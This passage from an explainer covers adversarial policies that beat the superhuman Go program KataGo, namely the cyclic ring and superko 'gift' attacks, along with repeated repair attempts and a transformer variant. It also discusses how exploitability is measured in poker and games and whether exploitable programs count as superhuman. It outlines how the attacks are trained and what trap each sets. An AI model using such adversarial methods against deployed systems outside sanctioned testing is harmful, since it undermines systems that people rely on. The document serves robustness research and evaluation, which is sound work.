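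In February 2024, Wu added positions from this attack to KataGo's training. By May the attack's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%. The researchers then trained another adversary, which built bigger, more stretched-out rings and beat the May network 75% of the time at the same number of visits. Its win rate was still rising when they stopped training it.

Each repair stopped the attack it was aimed at, but a closely related attack then worked. That is hard to reconcile with an isolated flaw, and it is what we would expect if the flaw were one of a family. Tseng and colleagues write that amateurs can stop all of these related attacks virtually every time by capturing the attacker's small group inside the ring in time.

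There may well still be only one flaw, a bad counting method that training never replaced. But that is just another way of describing a family of failures with a common cause.

The adversary with the bigger rings also beat the December 2023 network. At 65,536 visits it won 35% of games, while the adversary trained against that network won 27%. So the weakness to big rings existed before the February repair, though nobody had targeted it yet. This is a problem for the comparison with squeezing a balloon, in which fixing one weakness pushes another one out.

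The repair was also quite small. The researchers estimate that KataGo's training between December 2022 and December 2023 used about 10,400 V100 days. If 0.3% of that went on ring positions, the repair took around 30 V100 days, while the attackers used 1,098 to get past it. Much more training on ring positions might have worked better.

Training on special positions did fix KataGo's play in the flying knife, the corner sequence that Shin Jinseo had memorised. But a flying knife always starts from the same few moves. Rings differ in their size, their position, whether they contain an eye and what the attacker has inside them, and these features combine in a huge number of ways. A few hundred examples can cover most of an opening, but nowhere near all the fights around rings.

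### The gift attack

The gift attack involves no ring. The adversary that uses it trained against KataGo's December 2023 network and won 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions a move. The researchers estimate that this network is superhuman when it searches about 64 or more positions a move.

After KataGo gives away two stones, it cannot recapture because of the superko rule, which forbids any move that would recreate an earlier position of the whole board. The adversary has arranged the board so that the captured space gives one of its dead groups a second eye, which brings the whole group back to life.

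In one game on FAR AI's page, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. It first offered two stones for capture at move 206, when doing so was harmless, and kept offering them. At move 344, giving up the stones revived a group at the top of the board. KataGo still seemed to be ahead, but it made the same mistake on the left side at move 366 and lost by 10.5 points.

This mistake is odd because the network receives an input that marks moves the superko rule forbids, and the gift wouldn't help KataGo even if the rule didn't exist. However, changing the superko rule doesn't change the network's predictions in these positions. The same shape is harmless in most ordinary games, so KataGo has probably learned to treat it as safe without learning the exception.

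Wu found that older networks also misjudged the positions that the gift attack exploits, so later training probably didn't introduce the flaw. The attack never beat the 2022 network, even with almost no search, probably because the adversary was very specialised in getting the December 2023 network to reach those positions.

General weakness would explain an exploit unrelated to rings, but a family of ring flaws would not. Such an exploit is therefore some evidence of general weakness, at least when KataGo searches a few hundred positions a move. But the attack's win rate drops sharply when KataGo searches beyond 1,024 visits. Kellin Pelrine carried out the attack by hand against KataGo without search, but failed several times at 256 and 512 visits.

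Search helps here because the punishment comes only a few moves after the mistake, whereas a ring attacker facing a deeper search can set the trap further ahead. Pelrine's results fit this explanation, since he beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt with the bigger rings.

Wu also added gift positions to the training in February 2024, and the gift adversary then lost all 200 of its test games against the May network at 512 visits. This shows only that the repair works against a fixed attack. Tseng and colleagues didn't train a new gift attack against the May network, so we don't know whether the gift attack has variants, as the ring attack does.

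### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Perhaps KataGo needed more rounds of repair, with more training in each. The researchers tested this on the 2022 network, finishing in January 2024. They trained it against the original adversary, then trained the adversary against the repaired network, and repeated this until they had nine repaired networks. During each repair, the network played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its strength in ordinary games.

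The nine repairs together took 282 V100 days of compute, while training the nine attackers took 5,114, about 18 times as much. The third repair took only ten V100 days, against an attacker that had taken 439 to train. With a search of 256 positions a move, each repaired network soon beat the adversary it was training against more than 95% of the time, though rarely 100%.

The ninth adversary then won 59% of its games against the ninth network at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536, even though it had never trained against a search deeper than 512 visits. In total, the adversary had used 26% as much compute as the network.

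All nine adversaries targeted rings. Some built a large group inside the ring and some a tiny one, and a few let KataGo invade their territory and form the ring there. Each began as a copy of the one before, so it isn't surprising that they kept targeting rings. Their success is strong evidence that there are many ways to exploit rings, but it provides little evidence about whether KataGo has other weaknesses.

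The nine rounds also tested the prediction about corners, which failed. The repaired networks kept beating the old adversaries, probably because games from every earlier round were still in their training data. But what they learned from each adversary didn't generalise to the next kind of ring. The ninth adversary could also beat all the earlier networks, so the weakness it used was probably there from the beginning.

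It's less clear whether attacks were getting harder to find. The first adversary took 238 V100 GPU-days of training to progress to opponents searching 1,024 positions a move. The ninth took 1,005 GPU-days and reached only 512. Several in between stalled against opponents that searched far fewer positions. This fits the hope that serious flaws become rarer as repairs accumulate, but the researchers changed their settings along the way and found it hard to predict when an adversary would suddenly improve.

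Two further adversaries give more reason for optimism, because they rarely won at deep search. The researchers trained them against the ninth network without letting them practise on the eight before it, and both attacked rings. One won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The other passed on its first few moves, and its win rate fell from 91% to 5% over the same range. Without the ninth adversary, the repaired network might have looked fairly safe at deep search.

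The ninth adversary also won 36% of its games against KataGo's December 2023 network at 4,096 visits, without having trained against it. Wu had repaired that network separately, using hand-written positions instead of games against an adversary. If two separate repairs leave the same gap, probably neither removed the underlying cause.

The extra training left the ninth network slightly weaker than the unrepaired one, by about 107 Elo points at 4,096 visits, but still far stronger than any human. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program completely, and that the main obstacle is the resources needed to produce the attacks.

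### A program with a different architecture

For their other repair, the researchers replaced the convolutional part of the network with a vision transformer. A transformer can combine information from any two parts of the board in a single layer, so it doesn't have to pass a count from stone to stone. If KataGo misjudges rings only because its network has to do this, a transformer should do much better. When Wu proposed his explanation, he said he had no idea whether it would.

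The transformer was trained from scratch by self-play, using 563 V100 GPU-days. It needs a lot of search to play at the highest level, but at 65,536 visits its estimated rating was 3974, above the highest rating any human had reached, 3877. On the KGS server, at a slightly weaker setting, it won two of three games against professionals. It lost the other after misplaying the flying knife opening, because its training had not included KataGo's special positions for that opening.

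Without retraining, the original cyclic adversary won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. After another 409 V100 days of training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the transformer by hand at that visit count, and found this the easiest of these attacks to carry out.

The researchers then ran their own version of Wu's edited-position test. On a small 11×11 board, they built a ring position that Black was winning. The transformer, searching 512 positions, gave White a 79.9% chance of winning. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, its estimate for White fell to 1.7%. When it searched 2,048 positions, it evaluated the original board correctly.

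FAR AI conclude that this rules out convolutional networks as the root cause. That seems right if they mean that the problem isn't limited to convolutional networks. A transformer with more layers, or some other design, might still learn to judge rings properly. The researchers doubt that a slightly deeper transformer would, because theirs was also highly vulnerable on 13×13 boards, where it has less distance to cover. They also found that it became more vulnerable as it got stronger, as did a small convolutional network they trained the same way for comparison.

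Wu's explanation still holds in a weaker form. A transformer can also learn a shortcut that fails on loops, and if loops are rare in training, training won't correct it. The shortage of examples is then the main cause of the flaw, and the game of telephone may only make it worse.

A 2025 experiment suggests that the architecture matters somewhat. Ju, Wu and colleagues, in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, compared an ordinary convolutional network with one that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. Each network played 30 games against the original cyclic adversary from each of 24 positions with a ring already on the board. The adversary's success rate was 70.44% against the convolutional network and 23.91% against the mixed one.

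The mixed network was clearly better at judging rings, but it was tested only against a fixed attack. The transformer that Tseng's team trained also looked fairly safe until they retrained the adversary against it. Ju and colleagues didn't retrain theirs, so their result doesn't show how the mixed network would do against an adversary trained to beat it.

Their experiment also shows that self-play isn't necessary for the problem. Both of their networks learned from a million games between strong human players and never played against themselves, yet the convolutional one still lost most of its games. Humans rarely build large rings either, so a shortage of examples would explain the problem with or without self-play. Blaming self-play is still reasonable in a broader sense, because a training method that searched for the network's weaknesses would produce the missing examples. Tseng and colleagues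 suggest training against many different strategies, but they didn't test this.

### KataGo's networks in 2026

KataGo now uses transformers. Its developers released the first version that officially supports them on 29 July 2026 and added transformers to the main training run on 25 August, according to KataGo's training site. By November, a transformer was the strongest network in the run. The developers say these networks are stronger and more efficient than the older ones, but that training problems are probably still holding them back.

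Nobody has published a test of cyclic or gift attacks against these transformers or the other networks that KataGo released in 2025 and 2026. The most recent published results are for the May 2024 network, which lost 56% of its games to a newly trained adversary even with a deep search. Nate Morse says the obvious versions of the ring trick no longer work. This is plausible, since KataGo has had years of training on ring positions, but the May 2024 network could also beat those versions.

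The new networks might do better. They have had two more years of training, and Ju and colleagues give some reason to think that transformer layers help with rings. But the ratings on KataGo's site come from games between its own networks, and those ratings kept rising during the years when every network had this flaw.

Testing them may not take much compute. The adversary that beat the May 2024 network needed only 293 V100 GPU-days on top of its earlier training, though each training game would take more compute with larger networks. Someone would also have to update the attack software to work with KataGo's newer code. Tseng and colleagues gave that as their reason for leaving out the larger networks that KataGo began releasing in May 2024.

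## Measuring how exploitable a system is

Attacks on KataGo's repaired networks have had win rates from 3% to 92%, depending on the attack and on how deeply KataGo searched. To compare systems, researchers would like a measure of worst-case performance that doesn't depend on which attack someone tried. Game theory has such a measure, called exploitability. Nobody can compute it for a game as large as Go, so researchers have to estimate it from the attacks they can find.

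### What exploitability means

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player gains the other loses. The value of the game is a player's average result when both sides play perfectly. A best response is the counter-strategy that earns the most against a particular player, and it assumes complete knowledge of how that player plays. Then

exploitability = value of the game − player's average result against a best response

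For example, a rock-paper-scissors player might pick rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. A win counts as 1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0.

| Opponent always plays | Wins | Losses | Opponent's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| Paper | 50% | 25% | 0.25 |
| Scissors | 25% | 50% | −0.25 |

An opponent who mixes these choices earns a weighted average of the three gains, so nobody can do better than always playing paper. The value of the game is 0 and the player gets −0.25 against paper, so the exploitability is 0.25. It would be 1 for someone who always played rock and 0 for someone who picked each option a third of the time.

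Any exploit gives a lower bound on exploitability, because a best response does at least as well and may do much better. A tester who tried only rock and scissors against this player would break even or lose, and might conclude that the player had no weakness. A tester who chose at random between rock and paper would gain 0.125, which is half the player's true exploitability.

In many games one side has an advantage, so the definition subtracts the game's value. Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, for example, is noughts and crosses in which players can't see each other's moves. The first player averages about 0.67 when both sides play perfectly, so a second player who averages about −0.67 against the best possible opponent is playing perfectly.

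Researchers usually combine the results from both seats. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) reports the average, while other papers report the sum, called NashConv. The sum is twice the average, so readers need to know which one each paper uses before comparing figures.

### Exact answers in small games

To compute a best response exactly, researchers fix the strategy of the player they are testing and work backwards from the end of the game, where the results are known. At each of that player's turns, they average the results of its possible moves, weighted by how likely it is to make each one. At each of the opponent's turns, they choose the move with the best average result for the opponent. If the opponent can't see everything, it has to make the same choice in all the situations it can't tell apart, so researchers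 weight each situation by how likely it is.

Measuring exploitability requires a calculation over the whole game, so it is feasible only for fairly small games. *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Bowling and colleagues, 2011) made it practical for heads-up limit hold'em, a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes and about 10^14 decision points. The program Polaris had beaten professionals at this game in 2008. According to course slides from Swarthmore College, Polaris's exploitability was about a quarter of a big bet per game. Being able to measure exploitability helped researchers reduce it, and within a few years *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) reported that the game was essentially solved.

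Rudolph and colleagues have since released software that computes exact exploitability for five games, including Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, each with millions of situations that a player can distinguish. The software takes under two minutes per game. They used it to compare seven training methods over 7,000 training runs. Fairly simple forms of self-play, which reward the program for keeping some randomness in its moves, did at least as well as methods designed to find and counter best responses.

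That is some evidence that self-play itself isn't to blame for KataGo's weaknesses. But four of the five games are quite similar, and all five involve hidden information and are tiny compared with Go.

### Local best response in poker

No-limit hold'em lets players bet any number of their chips, which raises the number of decision points above 10^160. This makes it impossible to calculate exploitability exactly, so Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, built an attacker that looks only one action ahead. They call the method local best response.

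The attacker starts by treating every pair of cards its opponent could hold as equally likely. Each time the opponent acts, the attacker looks up how often the opponent's strategy would take that action with each pair, and updates the probabilities. On its turn, the attacker estimates what each option would earn if nobody bet afterwards.

Suppose the pot holds 15 chips, the attacker must add 5 to stay in, and it has a 40% chance of winning. Calling is worth 0.4 × 15 − 0.6 × 5, or 3 chips. Suppose that if it also raised by 15, the opponent would fold half the time, and that the attacker would win 30% of the remaining hands, because the opponent would keep only the better ones. Raising is then worth

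0.5 × 15 + 0.5 × (0.3 × 30 − 0.7 × 20) = 5 chips

so it raises. The attacker plays many thousands of hands like this, and its average winnings are a lower bound on the opponent's exploitability.

Lisý and Bowling tested four bots from an annual computer poker competition, including the second- and third-placed bots from 2016. The top three bots that year finished within 0.024 big blinds per hand of each other. (A big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand.) Yet every bot they tested lost more than 3.18 big blinds per hand to the attacker, which is more than four times the 0.75 a player would lose by folding every hand.

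The bots' ranking in the competition also differed from their ranking by losses to the attack. Slumbot, which placed second, lost about 4.0 big blinds per hand to the attacker's best version, while Act1, which placed third, lost about 3.3.

These figures depended heavily on the attacker's settings. The attacker won 0.76 big blinds per hand from Slumbot when it could use 56 bet sizes from the start, and 3.76 when it had to wait until the third round of betting to use them. Slumbot was equally exploitable both times, but the attacker won less in the first case because it bet too early.

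### Training an attacker

Local best response relies on rules of thumb about poker. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Bard and colleagues, 2022) replaced them with a neural network that learns to beat a frozen opponent and searches ahead using the opponent's move probabilities. This method works for many games and is close to the one that produced the cyclic attack on KataGo.

The first tests used seven small games where the exact exploitability was known. Against opponents that were close to perfect but still exploitable, the method found between 95% and 99.9% of it. In no-limit poker, the method won 1.26 big blinds per hand from a reconstruction of Slumbot. That is more than the 0.76 above but less than a third of what the carefully tuned poker attacker won, so the more general method missed most of a known weakness.

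They then attacked two versions of AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, that they had trained to play Go. One version won 23% of its games against the other, a gap of about 207 Elo points. The trained attacker won about 20% of its games against this weaker version and about 40% against the stronger one. A developer who played the two versions against each other and chose the winner would have picked the one easier to exploit.

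Timbers and colleagues then trained the attacker in stages, against a victim that searched more at each stage, and the attacker's win rate rose to around 90%. Wang and colleagues give the results as a 90% win rate when AlphaZero didn't search and 65% when it ran 800 simulations a move. They estimate that AlphaZero with 800 simulations played at least as well as a top-200 professional.

The earlier 20% and 40% were therefore far below what an attacker could achieve. They show which version was easier to beat with that method and amount of training, but because both are lower bounds, they don't show which version is more exploitable.

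Researchers have recently applied the same approach to other games. *VGC-Bench* (2025), a project on competitive Pokémon battles, reports that trained attackers won about 100% of their games against each of the project's four top-rated agents. The project's best agent had won games against a player who had qualified for the world championships.

Such tests are still not routine. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) call their agent superhuman because it topped the public rankings of an online strategy game for ten weeks and beat the two strongest human players, one of them by 189 games to 67. This is good evidence about average-case performance, but the main paper describes no attempt to train an opponent against the agent.

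### Tests on single positions

Testing a program's judgement of individual positions takes much less work than training an opponent. But when the program is stronger than any human, nobody may know the right answer. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, get around this by looking for pairs of answers that can't both be right.

They tested Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess program, on four rules:

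- A position should have the same evaluation before and after a move that is the only legal one.
- Rotating or reflecting the board should change nothing if there are no pawns and no castling.
- Swapping the two players' positions should change nothing except who is who.
- The evaluation should hardly change after the program's own recommended move.

Leela rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Rotating or reflecting the board changed its rating by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases, but by more than 0.5 in only 0.09%. In one position from a master-level game, it gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move, then put the chance at 0% once Black had played it. When Leela searched eight times as many positions, the number of failures fell only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. A search that deliberately looked for failures found up to nine times as many as random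 sampling.

Settings also affect the results for Stockfish, another chess program. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes two studies of it. The first found inconsistencies for every rule it tested. The second reproduced them under the same conditions, but found that Stockfish was much more consistent when it searched more deeply and the positions came from real games.

Hu and colleagues ran similar tests on six language models from 2025, which did far worse. Each model's evaluations of a board and its rotated version were within three pawns' worth of each other in at most 10.6% of pairs. The models often wrongly declared the rotated positions illegal. An average over only the pairs with two ordinary scores would leave out those failures, and for one model it would cover just 32 of the 500 pairs. The researchers therefore recommend reporting the share of all pairs that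 are consistent.

Lan and colleagues added stones to Go positions and used a stronger judge, a version of the program running 800 simulations, to check both the altered board and the tested program's reply. With two added stones, KataGo at 50 simulations chose a losing move in positions from 58% of the games they tried. Amateur players reviewed a sample of the mistakes and agreed that 90% were obvious.

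The main objection is that some of these positions would never arise in play. KataGo's network takes the recent moves as input as well as the board, and Wang and colleagues point out that the added stones make it look as if KataGo had just chosen a poor move. Leela's rotated boards have a similar problem, because positions without pawns are rare in master games. In the swapped positions, which came from real games, Leela's ratings differed by more than 0.05 in only 0.4% of cases.

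These errors are real, but they don't give a lower bound on exploitability, because the positions may be unreachable and a program can misjudge a position yet still play the right move. They mainly help developers and attackers decide where to look.

### Why the cost of an attack matters

We would learn little from KataGo's exact exploitability, even if someone could compute it. Every imperfect Go program can be beaten by some line of play, so almost all of them would get the worst possible score if they played without randomness. The programs differ in how hard it is for an opponent to find such a line.

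Timbers and colleagues compared a player that always folds with one that uses a fairly sophisticated strategy in Leduc poker, a toy version of poker. The two players' exact exploitability is almost the same, at 1 and 1.01, but their attacker took longer to learn to exploit the sophisticated one.

Training compute is the usual measure of how hard a system is to exploit. Tseng and colleagues trained adversaries against a network they had repaired nine times. One adversary used less than 5% as much training compute as the network, but it rarely won when the network searched deeply. The one that still won often against deep search used 26%. Neither attack is better in both respects, so a report needs to give both the training compute and the conditions under which the attack was tested.

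A percentage also depends on which compute total the attack is compared with. Tseng and colleagues say that getting past KataGo's December 2023 repair took 8% of the compute used for the defence. The defence total must include a lot of ordinary training, because the attack probably used over 30 times as much compute as the training on ring positions alone.

Search during the game takes additional compute. Against KataGo at 8 visits, the passing adversary won 88% of its games when it simulated KataGo's search exactly, but 15% when it used its usual rough model of KataGo's replies.

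Attackers also need access to the victim. To use local best response, they must know what a bot would do with every hand it might hold. The KataGo adversaries had to query KataGo's network, which isn't possible with a program that people can only play against online. Attacks on a hosted program may therefore fail because the attackers have little access, even if it has the same flaws as a program they could query.

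Human attackers may need no compute, but they need skill and time to practise. Players told the Pokémon researchers that strong humans could adapt to the agent and beat it after enough games in a row. Tseng and colleagues describe a related but separate standard of robustness, which a program fails if anyone can get it to make a game-losing blunder that a human wouldn't make. A program could fail that standard even if a computer attack on it would take a lot of compute.

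### What a failed attack shows

If an attack fails in all of n independent games, its true success rate could still be above zero. The highest rate p that is reasonably compatible with the result satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 3/n, with 95% confidence. The passing adversary's 1,600 straight losses to the defended KataGo therefore put its chance of winning below about 0.2% a game, yet the cyclic adversary went on to beat the same version almost every time. The limit of 0.2% was correct, but it applied only to the passing attack, and another 1,600 losses would not have made it apply to anything else.

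An attack can also fail because it is badly designed. An ideal attacker would win about 50 big blinds per hand from a poker player who always calls, but Lisý and Bowling's attacker won nothing from this player when they allowed it only to fold or call. Their attacker lost 0.54 big blinds per hand to another bot that they knew was exploitable, but won 2.40 per hand when they gave it more bet sizes.

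Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, compared five ways of choosing moves against small language models trained on chess games. The attacker could make only legal moves and succeeded if the model replied with an illegal one. Against one model, the success rates ran from 17% to 97%. Two of the purpose-built attacks succeeded 52% and 54% of the time, less often than random moves, which succeeded 67% of the time. Someone who tried only one method could have concluded that the model was fairly hard to exploit or very easy to exploit, depending on the method.

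How much a failure should reassure us depends on how likely the attack was to find a flaw if there was one. Call that probability d. If there is no serious flaw, the attack is certain to fail, and if there is one, it fails with probability 1 − d. The failure therefore favours "no serious flaw" by a Bayes factor of

1 / (1 − d)

The factor is only 1.1 when d is 10%, but it rises to 2 at 50% and 10 at 90%. Playing more games with the same finished attack does little to raise d, but training for longer or trying different methods can raise it a lot. The cyclic adversary rarely beat a deep search until nearly 500 million training steps, so researchers who had stopped at 400 million might have reported that search solved the problem.

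Nobody knows d for a new system, but researchers can estimate it roughly by running the same attack, with the same budget, on a system with a known flaw. For Go, they could use an old KataGo network. If the attack can't find the ring weakness there, its failure against a newer network is little evidence that the newer network is sound. If it can, its failure against the newer network is more reassuring, though that network's flaws may be harder to find.

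### What a report of an exploit should state

- The exact version of the victim, its search settings, its time limits and any handicap. Otherwise readers may take a win over a weakened program as a win over the superhuman one.
- The number of attempts, including failed ones, and how the researchers chose the attack they reported. Otherwise a lucky win can look like a reliable method.
- Wins and losses at each setting, with confidence intervals. A single headline figure can hide the fact that an attack stops working when the victim searches more.
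- How well the attacker does against ordinary opponents. Without this, readers can't distinguish an exploit from stronger play.
- The attacker's training compute, search, access and practice, and what any percentages are relative to. Leaving these out makes it easy to misjudge who could repeat the attack.
- Whether the attacker reached the losing position through legal play from the start of a game. If not, readers may mistake a misjudged position for a way to win.
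- The scoring rules, and how the researchers counted refusals, crashes and invalid answers. Dropping these cases can make a system look much better or worse than it is.
- Whether any test of a repair used a fixed attack or an adaptive one. A repaired system can beat the old attack every time and still lose to a slight variation on it.
- Which other attacks failed, how much effort went into them, and whether they work on a system with a known flaw. Otherwise a weak search can pass for evidence that there is nothing left to find.
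- Game records, and code where it is safe to publish it. Without them, other people can't check whether two reported exploits are really the same one.

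## Whether an exploitable system is still superhuman

KataGo beats professionals at ordinary Go, yet Kellin Pelrine, an amateur, used the ring trick to beat a version of it almost every time. People who accept both facts still disagree about whether to call KataGo superhuman. Shin Jinseo's match win in 2026 doesn't help them decide, because he had two handicap stones.

### The argument about preparation

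The explainer *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* originally had a title that described Go as "unsolved". The case for such a title is that AlphaGo's 4–1 win over Lee Sedol convinced people that programs had overtaken humans, so a program that keeps losing matches to a strong amateur should not count as superhuman. The commenter who objected to the title credited the amateur's wins to the computer search that had found the strategy.

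The reply compared the search to studying the chess champion Magnus Carlsen's games with a computer before playing him. If the computer found a refutation of an opening he liked, we would still credit the player with the win, just as we would if the refutation came from a friend or an opening book that Carlsen hadn't read. Players win by knowing things their opponents don't, and the score doesn't depend on where they learned them.

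The critic answered that the researchers had done much more than study old games, since they could query KataGo's network as often as they liked. If someone trained a program to beat Carlsen by querying a simulator of him millions of times, the critic thought it borderline whether that person would be the one beating him, because with enough computer help the human is no longer playing.

The other side agreed that it would be cheating for a computer to supply moves during the game. But if the computer helps only beforehand, the player has to remember what they learned from it. Nobody can memorise a winning reply to everything KataGo might do, so the lesson must be short and general, and the player must work out how to apply it on each new board. If a human coach taught a lesson like that, we would call it a tactic or a strategy.

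The person making this argument acknowledged that it has a limit. Suppose the computer's advice was to open with two particular bad moves, after which Carlsen would have a stroke and start playing at random. Following that advice wouldn't count as beating Carlsen, no matter how much computation it took to find.

The ring trick is somewhere between a normal tactic and the stroke. It relies partly on knowledge of Go, because the ring is in danger and the attacker captures it under the ordinary rules. It also relies on knowledge of KataGo, and someone who tried the same plan at a Go club would usually lose.

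Who deserves the credit doesn't settle whether KataGo is superhuman, though. Even if the computer deserves all of it, KataGo still loses to a person who remembers the exploit and plays without help.

### Would a champion have a flaw like this?

The commenter who defended the title didn't expect Carlsen to have any flaw that a generally weak player could use. They thought a program trained against him would find flaws and win consistently, but that only another top grandmaster could exploit the pattern, if humans could understand it at all. Another commenter expected Carlsen to have an answer ready for anyone who refuted one of his openings.

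Nobody can run this experiment. The adversary played about a million training games, which would take a human champion around 277 years at ten games a day. Carlsen would also learn from his losses, while KataGo's network stayed frozen throughout the attack. Wang and colleagues mention a similar problem with ratings on public Go servers, where humans can adjust to a bot over repeated games but the bot doesn't adapt.

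A frozen copy of a champion might therefore have some embarrassing flaws too, but probably none as crude as this one. KataGo can go a hundred moves without responding to a threat that someone who had played for a few months might see. Professionals have played in public for centuries without showing a comparable weakness.

### Why one rating can't describe the loop

The adversary that beats KataGo loses to amateurs, who would have no chance against KataGo in ordinary play, and humans can copy its attack. When the explainer's author first heard about the attack, it seemed obvious that the adversary must be a strong Go player and that no human could copy it. Both guesses would have been right if playing strength were transitive.

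The Elo formula can't represent a loop like this because it implies that

odds that A beats B = 10^((A's rating − B's rating)/400)

If we multiply the odds around a loop of three players, the ratings cancel:

odds(A beats B) × odds(B beats C) × odds(C beats A) = 10^0 = 1

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) shows that Elo ratings can reproduce a set of win rates exactly only if, for every three players, the odds of the first beating the second, the second beating the third, and the third beating the first multiply to 1. In a loop where each player usually beats the next, all three odds are greater than 1, so their product is too.

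Trying to rate the adversary shows how badly this fails. It won 97.3% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, which corresponds to a lead of 623 rating points. KataGo's rating is about 4500 at only 512 visits, so the adversary's would have to be at least 5120. Yet Tony Wang, a novice, beat the adversary in both of their games. Anyone who could beat it regularly would need an even higher rating, and should therefore lose to the world's best human less than once in 1,500 games.

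Balduzzi and colleagues examined a milder loop among older Go programs: a version of AlphaGo that used its value network, another that used its policy network, and Zen.

| Match | Actual win rate | Elo's prediction | Multidimensional Elo's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value version against policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy version against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against value version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

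Elo picks the wrong favourite in two of the three matches. The last column comes from an extension that Balduzzi and colleagues proposed, which gives each player two extra numbers, x and y. When A plays B, it adds this term to the difference in their ratings:

x(A) × y(B) − y(A) × x(B)

The term changes sign if A and B swap places, as it should, since whatever helps one player hurts the other. Each player's two numbers define an arrow from the centre of a circle. Three players with arrows of equal length, pointing in evenly spaced directions, will form a rock-paper-scissors loop, even if their ordinary ratings are equal.

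The extra numbers make the results harder to interpret. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022), which proposes a related method, acknowledges that one number per player easily gives a ranking, while its own scores may not. It also notes that Elo can fail without any loop. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, Elo predicts that A will beat C about 69% of the time. If the true figure is 90%, the players still have a clear order, but no set of ratings fits all three results.

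Go programmers knew that wins between programs could form loops before anyone attacked KataGo. *SAI* (2019), which describes another Go program, reports that training runs like that program's regularly produce "rock-paper-scissors" triples of networks, and that Elo ratings can't account for them.

A player's rating also depends on which opponents it meets, as *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) explains. KataGo's rating is high because it is estimated from matches against ordinary players and programs. Suppose we rated only KataGo, the adversary and a novice, and the adversary beat KataGo, KataGo beat the novice, and the novice beat the adversary, each in 97% of their games. All three would get the same rating, and Elo would predict even odds in every game.

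Balduzzi and colleagues also proposed Nash averaging, a rating method that weights opponents or tests by the equilibrium of a game in which players choose among them. Adding copies of an easy opponent therefore doesn't change the ratings. When they applied the method to Atari video games in 2018, humans tied with the best programs, which suggested to them that AI had not yet surpassed humans there. But in a pool of only KataGo, the adversary and the novice, all three would tie, because each breaks even against the equilibrium mix. Few people would want a ranking that puts a novice level with KataGo, so Nash averaging isn't a good substitute for the usual meaning of "superhuman" either.

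### Do loops disappear as players get stronger?

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, argued that real-world games mostly resemble a spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents the number of loops at that level (A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A). The shape is widest in the middle, where players have many styles that counter one another. It narrows towards the upper end because style matters less among the strongest players, and towards the lower end because few strategies lose to everything. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) summarises the claim as many loops at medium skill, few at low skill and "fewer still for high skill levels".

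Czarnecki and colleagues proved that Go has a loop of at least 2^1000 strategies, each of which beats the next. In their proof, each player first encodes an identification number in the order in which it fills 180 points on its own half of the board. This order can encode about 1,000 bits. Both players then look up the two numbers in a table that determines who should win, and the loser resigns. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including a giant loop. Nobody plays Go like this, but the proof shows that the rules allow such loops.

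"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" uses experiments, not a proof, to support its claim that loops of strategies that beat one another shrink as skill rises. The experiments sampled roughly 1,000 programs per game. For Go, these were simple search programs playing on a 3×3 board. They looked ahead by different amounts, and some tried to lose. The loops were largest at medium skill and much smaller near the top, though they didn't disappear. This is thin evidence about full-size Go, since a 3×3 board has no room for the large rings of stones that confuse KataGo.

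Wang and colleagues take the claim to imply that results involving a program as strong as KataGo should be mostly transitive. Their adversary is an exception, and how much it counts against the claim depends on which version of the claim we consider.

In the strictest version, strategies fall into layers, and every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one. Strategies that form a loop must therefore share a layer. KataGo, the adversary and the novice would share one, along with any professional who loses to KataGo and beats the adversary. Because that layer would contain both novices and KataGo, it would be useless for measuring skill.

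But Czarnecki and colleagues say that real games don't divide this neatly, and offer a looser version. They find an equilibrium mix of all the strategies, put the ones it uses in the top cluster, then remove those and repeat with the rest. Each cluster as a whole does at least as well as the ones below it, but a member can still lose to a member of a lower cluster. So a single upset like the adversary's doesn't contradict this version.

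The spinning-top hypothesis also doesn't specify how close to perfect play a program must be before loops become rare. KataGo could be far stronger than every human and still be at a skill level where loops are common. That would be consistent with the hypothesis, but being stronger than any human would then not guarantee that a program is safe from weak players who know the right trick.

A proper test would compare how easily trained adversaries beat programs of different strengths. The few results so far don't favour the hypothesis. Tseng and colleagues attacked a transformer that became more vulnerable as it got stronger, and the first attacker trained by Timbers and colleagues won more often against the stronger of two AlphaZero versions. But both results depend on particular attacks, so they don't show how many loops there are at each level.

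The question matters for training. Czarnecki and colleagues show that, in a neatly layered game, a program will keep improving if it trains against a pool of opponents at least as large as the relevant layer. Plain self-play uses a pool of roughly one, so it is guaranteed to work only at levels where strategies don't beat one another in loops. The Go attack is good evidence that KataGo hadn't reached a level without loops.

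### Which disagreements are about the word

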